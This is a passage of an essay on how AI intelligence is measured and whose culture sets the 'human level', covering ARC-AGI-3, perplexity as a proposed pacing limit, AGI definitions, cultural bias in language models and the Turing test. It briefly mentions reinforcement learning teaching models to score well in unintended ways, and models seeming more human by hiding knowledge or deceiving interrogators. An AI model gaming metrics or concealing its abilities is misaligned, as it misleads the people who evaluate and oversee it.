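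The complaint about vagueness is weaker, because K is exact once someone has chosen a machine. The complaint about likelihood is stronger, but some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so if infinitely many environments share a limited amount of weight, sufficiently long programs must each get very little. However, this doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall or which environments should come first. For example, a weighting could favour programs of exactly a million bits and still meet this requirement.

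Dominitz and Manski prefer to think about intelligence through decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. A sensible decision maker first discards any option that another option dominates. They say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ways. Two agents could therefore choose differently without either being less intelligent.

Majority voting among environments might seem fairer, but it can fail to rank three agents. If each environment gets one vote on which of two agents is more intelligent, B beats A by two votes to one. But if the environments rank three agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

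The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when a finite number of voters rank three or more options, any rule that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats environments as the voters and agents as the options. A single environment would be a very poor basis for ranking agents, because any agent's result there can be matched by an agent that repeats the same moves and ignores everything around it. The paper therefore uses a version of the theorem for infinitely many voters, which allows rules without a dictator. But mathematicians can prove only that such rules exist, and can't write one out. There are also many such rules, and when two agents each win in infinitely many environments, different rules can pick different winners.

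### Arbitrary choices and cultural ones

Leike and Hutter's result refutes the idea that mathematics alone supplies a single scale of intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence depends on culture. The choice of reference machine is arbitrary because nothing in the mathematics favours one machine over another. A choice is cultural when a community's values or practices explain it. No community has traditional views about reference machines, so a relativist can't present the machine that rewards idleness as the standard of an actual society.

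The choice of reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Many other arbitrary choices are harmless. For example, whether a country measures height in feet or metres is partly an accident of history, but it never changes which of two people is taller.

Somebody still has to choose the machine, and people tend to find familiar things natural. A programming language with built-in commands for arithmetic makes number puzzles short to write, and one with built-in commands for kinship and obligation would make village quarrels short to describe. Existing languages are mostly of the first kind because engineers and mathematicians designed them for their own work. If researchers chose a machine because it felt natural to them, their culture could unintentionally affect the weights.

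### Starting from what people know

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet abandoned the idea of a scale for every possible mind, arguing that we can measure generality only over some range of tasks and that the human range is the sensible one to use. People are less general than they seem. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a set of dots but poor at finding a long one, though the two problems are equally easy to state.

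Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can raise it by adding training data or building in the solutions. A system therefore scores higher when the new tasks differ greatly from what it has met before, and lower when it needed a lot of built-in knowledge or experience. To compare machines with people, he proposed tests that require only the basic knowledge people develop very early in life, such as that objects persist, that others have goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work. In his own test, ARC, the test-taker looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

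The measure is openly centred on people, but it could be neutral between human cultures if this early knowledge is the same everywhere. It also improves on ordinary intelligence tests by taking experience into account. A British child who has done hundreds of printed puzzles should get less credit for the same score than a Kunene child who has never seen one.

That experience is hard to measure. Nobody knows how many hours of puzzle books are worth a year of school, or how to compare either with a machine's training data. Like Raven's matrices, ARC also depends on knowing that a grid on a page or screen contains a rule to look for. Not all children know this, even if they all know that objects persist.

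### Newer definitions

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) also considers existing definitions too human-centred, and proposes that intelligence combines predicting the future accurately with benefiting from the predictions. This covers a lot of what people and machines do, but what counts as a benefit depends on someone's goals. Both of the boys with charcoal to sell could predict the price in town. To say whether the one who kept the money benefited more, we have to decide if a boy is better off with cash or with a family that has eaten.

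Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in judging a definition by how closely it matches ordinary usage and how exact, fruitful and simple it is, and doesn't claim to have found the only correct one. When Carnap applied this method to the word "probability", he found that people were using it for two separate concepts that no broader concept could cover. The same could be true of "intelligence". If some people mean something like *rieko* and others also include consideration for other people, no single definition will satisfy both groups.

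A different proposal measures how much a system can do for its size. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence density as

log *N* / *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01. A table with 10,000 entries takes about 70,000 bits, and its density is only about 0.0002. A general method of multiplying stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density grows without limit. Choi says that such a system knows multiplication, whereas the table has only memorised it.

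This useful distinction holds wherever people multiply. But it applies only where people agree on the correct answers, and they may not agree on the correct way to settle a quarrel. It also gives no way to weigh multiplication against anything else. Choi accepts that intelligence is always relative to a domain, and regards this as a fact about intelligence rather than a fault in the measure.

Majumdar goes further and offers a proof that general intelligence is relative. The proof takes the example of A and B to its extreme. Given one task that an agent does well and another that it does badly, the agent passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second.

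Majumdar's theorem on fragility is more informative. Suppose an agent counts as general if it fails on no more than 5% of tasks by weight. Moving slightly more than 5% of the weight onto a task it fails will disqualify it, whatever else it can do. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but his proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A smaller change is enough only when the agent is already near the limit. The classification is therefore fragile mainly for borderline systems, and a machine that failed at almost nothing would lose its status only after a larger change in the weights.

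### Whose text does the model predict?

Using prediction to measure AI is a fairly old idea. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words can be stored in less space, and Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to replace the Turing test with text compression. In late 2026 the idea became part of a public argument about how fast AI should advance.

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts the next token, a token being a word or part of one. Its logarithm is the model's average surprise over a text of *n* tokens:

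log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

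About a week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

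Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan compared it with an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

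| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in capability. A limit based only on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite coming out almost three years apart. Anyone who relied on this measure would have thought that AI made little progress between 2023 and late 2025.

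OpenAI had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan also warned, according to IT之家, that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on it might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in unintended ways. The alternatives he favours include indexes based on capability tests. These would show the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but someone has to choose the tests and decide how much each counts.

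Perplexity requires a similar choice, because the score depends on the text. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of the training data. Outsiders therefore can't check the figures, an objection that Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* credits to the publication The Brief. Microsoft was able to report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because OpenAI let it use the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies report bits per byte instead, since their models divide text into tokens differently. That would make the units comparable, but companies would still have to choose which text to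 use.

Here the choice is clearly cultural as well as arbitrary. The staff of one software company wrote the code for their own purposes, and a model that predicts it well may not predict Luo proverbs or the minutes of a village meeting equally well. The choice wouldn't affect how models rank if those better at one kind of text were always better at every other kind. But OpenAI itself says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models were trained on. OpenAI chose code because it relies on that measure most to track its own progress.

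That may be good enough for pacing. A warning threshold only has to track danger reasonably well, even if it isn't fair to every culture's idea of intelligence. But a limit "relative to people" also needs a human score. OpenAI's figures don't provide one, because they compare models only with one another, while an IQ places a person among other people. Testing people on the same code wouldn't help much, since most people can't read code, and a professional programmer who guessed the next token badly might still understand the program well.

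## Which humans set the "human level" in comparisons with AI?

Some measures of AI, unlike perplexity, come with a human level to reach. Researchers set that level either by giving the test to real people or by describing an imaginary person, and whom they choose to test or imagine affects how hard it is to reach.

### A test centre in San Francisco

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, has one of the best-documented human baselines. It consists of 135 small video games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells players the rules or the aim, so they have to work out how to win by pressing keys or clicking on cells and watching what changes. The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only the basic knowledge that people develop very early in life.

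For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Each game usually went to around ten people, sometimes more, and the designers considered keeping it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw the game.

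ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the participants varied in education, income, occupation and age, but the foundation didn't try to make them representative of any population. They could all get to an office in an American city on a weekday, and most had probably used screens for years. An unschooled herder from Kunene might have more trouble with the idea that coloured squares follow a hidden rule than with the rule itself.

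The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each game, not that anyone solved them all. ARC Prize has published results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones it uses for official scores. People solved these games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished, and in one game, 12 of the 14 people who tried it failed.

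The foundation measures the human level in actions. For each level of a game, it takes the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If this median is *h* and a machine needs *a* actions, the machine's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a cap. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the median therefore gets a quarter of the credit. The median excludes people who gave up, so the machine has to match the median finisher, who is probably better at the game than the median person.

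When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a second one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The second setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

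The second setup seems closer to the conditions in San Francisco, where people had no scratch pad but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize prefers to report both scores, because the standard setup is the same for every company's models and a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quoted when it launched Astra, said the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This is fair, and perhaps even modest, when measured by the number of actions, because the designers had removed games that were too hard for people but not those that were too hard for machines. It isn't true of cost yet, since the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while paying a person to attempt one costs about $13 before bonuses.

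ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is less orderly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

### An adult who has mastered everything

The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues sets the human level at a well-educated adult. It relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses, largely of tests from Western countries. The model has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* gives each of ten broad abilities up to 10 points:

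| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

(The ordinary average in Fourati's reworking came to 58%.) Both models are now old, so the totals say little about the best current systems.

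The paper sets its 100% mark using a long list of tasks with examples, and its main text doesn't mention any group of people whose results set the mark. A system should know what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, describe the goals of the Congress of Vienna, discuss how Greek sculptors posed their figures and solve a calculus problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a degree. Most graduates would presumably lose marks on the calculus or the sculpture, so GPT-5 was closer to a typical graduate than its score of 57% suggests. How much closer is unclear, because the paper gives no score for a typical graduate.

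Aguilera Briones praises this definition for specifying its comparison group precisely. The praise seems generous, because countries differ in what they expect a well-educated person to know. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. Three points depend on correct English usage, and the history examples have separate headings for Europe and the United States. Translation could fix the dependence on English but not the choice of history.

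The paper gives social skills no heading of their own. Understanding what other people believe earns 2 points under reasoning, and empathy falls within common sense. In the Luo study, by contrast, social and emotional qualities formed one of the two main clusters.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), propose comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma. The people and machines would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The researchers list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition.

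This is still a plan, as Burnell and colleagues report no human results and the AI systems in their charts are hypothetical. They require schooling because they want to know how machines will perform in real situations, where people often need knowledge from formal education. The requirement would exclude many of the adults Wray and colleagues tested in Guatemala, who had completed five grades on average. Burnell and colleagues also don't specify which country or countries the sample should represent, and a sample from Japan could set a different level from one in Nigeria.

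The framework places the machine in the human distribution for each of ten faculties separately, without combining the results into a total score. One milestone is to score above the human median in all ten. This avoids having to decide how much weight to give memory relative to social cognition, but someone still has to combine the tasks within each faculty.

Few people would reach this milestone, even though a machine that did might sound like an average person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Abilities do correlate, so the real proportion is higher. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in 11. If a machine were then exactly at the median in everything, out of 11 typical people, one would be better than the machine at everything, one would be worse at everything, and the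 other nine would each be better at some things and worse at others.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above all ten medians can match at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the system could match fewer than half of the people in all ten faculties at once. The same applies to their higher milestone, the 99th percentile in all ten. One person in a hundred would beat the machine in any given faculty, so up to one in ten could beat it in at least one.

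### Median adults, specialists and herders

ARC's scoring rule shows how much the comparison group can matter even when everyone plays the same game. Suppose seven people try a level. Five finish, in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions, and two give up. A machine then finishes in 25 actions.

| Who sets the human level | Actions | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 10 | 16% |
| Second-best player | 12 | 23% |
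| Median of those who finished | 20 | 64% |
| Median of everyone who tried | 25 | 100% |

ARC Prize has used two of these baselines, first the second-best player and then the median finisher. It switched because a lucky early choice could make one person's run unusually short. ARC Prize reports that the switch, together with a higher cap on scores, raised results by only about half a percentage point. The switch would matter far more for a machine that finishes most levels in about as many actions as a human.

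For skilled work, the median adult sets a very low standard. Most adults can't remove an appendix or draft a merger agreement, so a machine could be far better than the median adult at both and still be no use to a hospital or a law firm. A professional sets a more useful standard, but only in one profession, since a surgeon is probably close to the median adult at drafting merger agreements.

A machine that beats the best specialist in every field has beaten a composite person who doesn't exist. *ARC-AGI-3* includes a small example, a "best" first run that combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, even if a different person set each record. Adding levels or professions brings in more record holders, so the composite gets harder to beat even though no individual has improved. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by comparing machines with one educated person rather than with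 the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people.

Unschooled adults would probably set a lower standard than graduates on school-like tasks, such as repeating a list of words backwards, but they would set a higher one on other tasks, so it would be a mistake to put them at the bottom of a single scale. Tzeltal speakers, for example, have an unusual sense of direction, and would set a standard for it that most graduates couldn't reach. Someone who chose unschooled herders as the comparison group would probably also choose different tasks, such as finding a lost goat.

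A chatbot can't look for a goat, and the two frameworks differ on whether that matters. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills because it is meant to measure minds. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under "generation". The same system could therefore count as AGI under the first definition but fall short under the second because it isn't connected to a robot.

### Whose answers do the models give?

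Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, criticised the habit of calling language models "human-like" without saying which humans they resemble. They put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, similarity to GPT fell as cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

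This correlation comes from the survey, which asks about topics such as religion, trust and politics, although the paper's abstract presents it as a result about cognitive tasks. The survey's questions have no correct answers, so matching Americans' responses doesn't show that a model has reached their level of intelligence.

Another of the paper's experiments is closer to an intelligence test. Atari and colleagues gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies more often match things by category and choose hair and beard. People elsewhere more often match things that are used together and choose hair and shampoo. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. If a test accepted only the category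 answer, as in the example of the hoe, the spade and the yam, GPT would gain marks for answering as people in WEIRD societies tend to.

The language of the question may matter too. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found that GPT paid more attention to context and relationships in Chinese than in English, and replicated this with the Chinese model ERNIE. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) dispute the finding, so it isn't safe to conclude that a model takes on a different culture with each language.

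Models also differ from one another. Of the five tested in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to WEIRD values, and BLOOM, trained on text in many languages, was furthest from them. In *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities about their own culture less well the further that culture was from the United States, but Gemini did about equally well across regions. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that fell among those of Catholic European countries on a standard map of the world's values.

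Some newer results suggest that the models don't closely resemble any population. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the value profiles of leading models lie largely outside the human range. The distance between closed models and the global human average was 87% greater than the usual distance between human profiles. For open models, it was 43% greater. The difference extends beyond values. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested late-2025 models on the use of words like "this" and "that" in two languages, and in both, the models' answers differed from people's on most items.

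The broadest comparison, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario placed an ordinary behaviour, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. Four models estimated the average rating in each society. The differences between societies in their estimates were about half as large as the real ones. Their estimates also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

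When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name a society, the models gave ratings close to those they had given for the United States. But among the 90 societies, actual Americans' ratings were only the 4th to 24th closest to these default ratings, depending on the model. The models therefore defaulted to their own picture of America, which fit people in several other societies better than it fit Americans.

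Unlike opinions about religion, these estimates can be right or wrong, and knowing how to behave is part of what the Luo and many others mean by intelligence. The models' estimates look poor against survey averages, but the study did not compare them with individuals making the same estimates. An American guessing how Algerians and Saudis differ over flirting might do no better. Eriksson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models estimated American norms more accurately than most American participants did. A machine could therefore be above human level at this skill when compared with Americans judging American norms, but below it when compared with people in each society judging their own.

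This is why Atari still objects to comparing AI with people in general. In 2026, IT Brief Australia reported his advice to "be allergic to the term human".

### A person's test in a machine

A person's test score is evidence of abilities the test doesn't measure. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam can almost certainly remember a new client's name until next week, because learning that much law requires storing new memories. Scores from models don't support the same inference. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, a combination that would be astonishing in a healthy adult. The lack of measurement invariance is already a problem in comparisons between cultures, and it is likely to be worse in comparisons between people and models.

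A machine can also reach the right answer by using one ability in place of another. *A Definition of AGI* calls these substitutions "capability contortions". A model that can't form lasting memories may reread a huge record of past conversations each time, and a model with unreliable recall may look facts up. Burnell and colleagues point out that a history quiz no longer tests memory if the machine can search the internet. They still recommend testing each system with its built-in tools and giving people the same tools, because separating the tools from the model is increasingly impractical. The quiz would then be a fair comparison of how well people and machines search for information.

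Practice also complicates the comparison, since Raven's scores in Ghana rose with practice and a model can practise on millions of puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of ARC, the model's reasoning used the test's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the code was not in the instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC puzzles. The same score might therefore reflect fresh reasoning in a person and a good deal of training in a model. For the new version, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones.

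An AI's score can also depend partly on human help. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built to manage its memory of the game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the 97.1% score owed a lot to the researchers' strategy.

Even if AI systems have a general factor, as a universalist might hope, it could be a different thing from *g* in people. *A Definition of AGI* cites studies in which the capabilities of AI systems correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in the first stage of training. More computing would tend to raise many scores at once, which would produce a general factor. Differences in intelligence between people have other causes, even if their test scores correlate in a similar way.

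The scores can still support claims about performance. If a machine wins a game it has never seen, the win counts however the machine achieved it, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how. But a good score on a memory test isn't enough to conclude that the machine has a good memory.

### One person or a whole society

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger call comparing machines with individual people a category error. They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, on institutions and on a language that other people took thousands of years to develop, and groups can outperform even their best members.

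The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote *Which Humans?*, describes humans as a cultural species, which evolved to learn from others and which builds up tools, techniques and rules of thumb over generations. People then think with what they have inherited. Someone who does long division on paper is using a system of numerals that nobody alive invented. Even a person who takes a test alone relies on what many others worked out, so the score never reflects that person's work alone.

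But machines draw on much of the same inherited knowledge. A language model learns from text people have written, including numerals, algebra and published scientific results. Like a schoolchild, it doesn't have to reinvent long division. If using inherited knowledge counts as part of a person's intelligence, it seems that it should count as part of a machine's too.

Machines learn from an uneven sample of this inherited knowledge, though. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger note that about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Much of what a Kunene herder knows about animals and weather has probably never been written down. These gaps in the training text limit what current models can learn, but they don't make the models different in kind from people, since most people in London haven't inherited the herder's knowledge either.

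Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate. This is no longer true of all AI systems. For an early trial of ARC-AGI-3, the company Symbolica built a system in which one AI agent never played the game itself. It gave jobs to other agents and used their short summaries to keep track of the overall plan. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the agents together solved all three games that were public at the time. People designed this division of labour, but most human employees also work in organisations that other people designed.

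Cooperating agents may still lack things that Rodriguez Louro and Rodger consider essential, such as social bonds, bodily experience and responsibility for what they do. That lack would matter to someone whose idea of intelligence includes these things, as the Luo's might, but it doesn't prevent a group of agents from solving a problem that one agent couldn't.

"Category error" is therefore too strong, because we can say that one footballer is better than another even though football is a team game. The objection does show that outperforming individuals isn't the same as outperforming a society. A machine could outperform every individual scientist and still achieve less than the world's scientists do together. Musk makes this distinction in his forecasts, giving a later date for surpassing humanity collectively than for surpassing any one person.

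Comparisons should specify the machines as carefully as the people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns that one AI system can't necessarily do everything that several can do between them. A comparison that combines the achievements of different machines should also combine those of different people.

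When AI is compared with whole societies, human and machine abilities are hard to separate because people use machines. Genewein and colleagues tried to solve this by limiting their teams of experts to the technology of 2010. But a machine from 2026 has learned from work published since then, so it would have sixteen years of new techniques that the experts would lack.

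## Does the meaning of "intelligent" change as machines improve?

People's idea of intelligence may change between the day someone makes a forecast and the date the forecast is for. Alan Turing saw this possibility in a 1948 report, where he wrote that how intelligent something seems to us depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties (quoted in Proudfoot, 2022, *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*). He added that we feel little temptation to see intelligence in a thing when we can explain and predict what it does.

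### Two forecasts for the end of the century

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game, now called the Turing test, so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

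The forecast about language gives a date for a change in what educated people will accept as thinking, which is a cultural standard. It could come true because machines improved until they met the standard of 1950, or because people relaxed the standard. Similarly, a prediction that everybody will call chess a sport by 2050 could come true because chess came to involve physical exertion, or because people stopped expecting that of a sport. A poll would be the obvious way to check the forecast about language, although Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

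Turing wrongly forecast that by 2000 a program would fool interrogators in the game at least 30% of the time. People still beat the programs at a contest that year, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). Moor, the philosopher who coordinated the contest, concluded in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) that the result disconfirmed Turing's forecast. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, the best program at the 2008 Loebner Prize contest fooled 3 of 12 judges, or 25%.

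For a much larger test, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers gave some models little more than the aim of seeming human and some background information. They gave others a persona as well, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't pretend to know much. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators weren't just guessing. Over 1,023 games, interrogators took the AI for the human this often:

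| System | Online workers | Students | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't reliably tell it from a person, so GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed with the persona. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real people. Turing's forecast used a lower threshold, which both models met overall even without the persona, though not among the students. ELIZA came within three points of that threshold among the online workers, which suggests the threshold wasn't very high. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

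Turing was right about the game, but his prediction was up to 25 years too early. He also expected about a billion bits of storage to be enough. The LLaMa model has 405 billion parameters, which would need about 400 times as much storage even at one bit each.

The forecast about language is harder to judge. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, separates the forecast's two parts, the use of words and educated opinion. He argues that some non-experts treat language models as intelligent while some experts deny that they are, and that people in general find the models amazing without acknowledging them as intelligent. By 2025 it was normal to call some of them "reasoning models", but anyone who told a group of computer scientists that they really think could still expect disagreement. So the forecast was wrong for 2000 and at best half right in 2025.

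Jones and Bergen asked their participants how intelligent they thought AI was, but used the answers to look for a link with accuracy. They found one among the online workers but not among the students. Asking a large sample the same question every year would show whether opinion is changing, and in which direction.

### Two readings of the imitation game

Whether a shift in opinion could change which machines are intelligent depends on what the imitation game tests. On the usual reading, it tests behaviour. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, calls it a simple operational definition of intelligence, meaning that to be intelligent is to do well in the game. GPT-4.5 would then be intelligent, and would remain so even if people later changed their minds.

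Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the imitation game. Winning therefore can't be the definition of thinking, as Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to Turing's paper. Moor defends the more cautious view that success in the game is evidence of intelligence.

Proudfoot argues that for Turing, intelligence depends partly on the responses of suitable observers. Some philosophers say the same of colour, holding that a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. On this reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an imitation game where any topic is allowed. Passing is sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that fails might still be intelligent.

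This would explain why Turing hid the machine in his game, allowed it to deceive and counted the interrogator's mistakes. If he had wanted only to measure what a machine can do, he could have set it some problems. Proudfoot adds that hiding the contestants and using average interrogators keeps out individual bias, so the verdict isn't just a matter of taste.

Other philosophers disagree. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" in 1948, and Peter Millican takes this as a warning against prejudice, not as an account of what intelligence is. In *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), Wheeler also argues that Proudfoot's analysis falls short.

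Another difficulty with the 2025 results is that picking out the human was no longer much like picking out the contestant who seemed intelligent. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a contestant human was that it didn't know something. A machine could therefore seem more human by hiding what it knew, whereas in 1950 it probably had to seem intelligent to seem human.

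If Proudfoot is right, it also matters when the interrogators live. People's expectations of machines change much more over time than human eyesight does. An average interrogator from 1950, who had never met a chatbot, would probably have found GPT-4o far more convincing than interrogators did in 2025. The criterion gives one standard for everyone only if someone first decides whose responses count, and a relativist will say that each culture and period has its own average interrogator.

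### From chess to conversation

In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said that when a machine does something people thought only humans could do, they call its method "really rather base" and say they "wouldn't call it thinking". This tendency to stop counting a task as intelligent once machines can do it later became known as the AI effect. It is hard to reconcile with his forecast that people would come to speak of machines as thinking, because it makes them less willing to do so as machines improve.

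Chess is the standard example. In the 1940s people regarded it as a model of intellectual activity, and Turing used it for the first version of his imitation game. A judge played against a person and a "paper machine", another person following written rules, and Turing reported that it could be quite hard to tell them apart.

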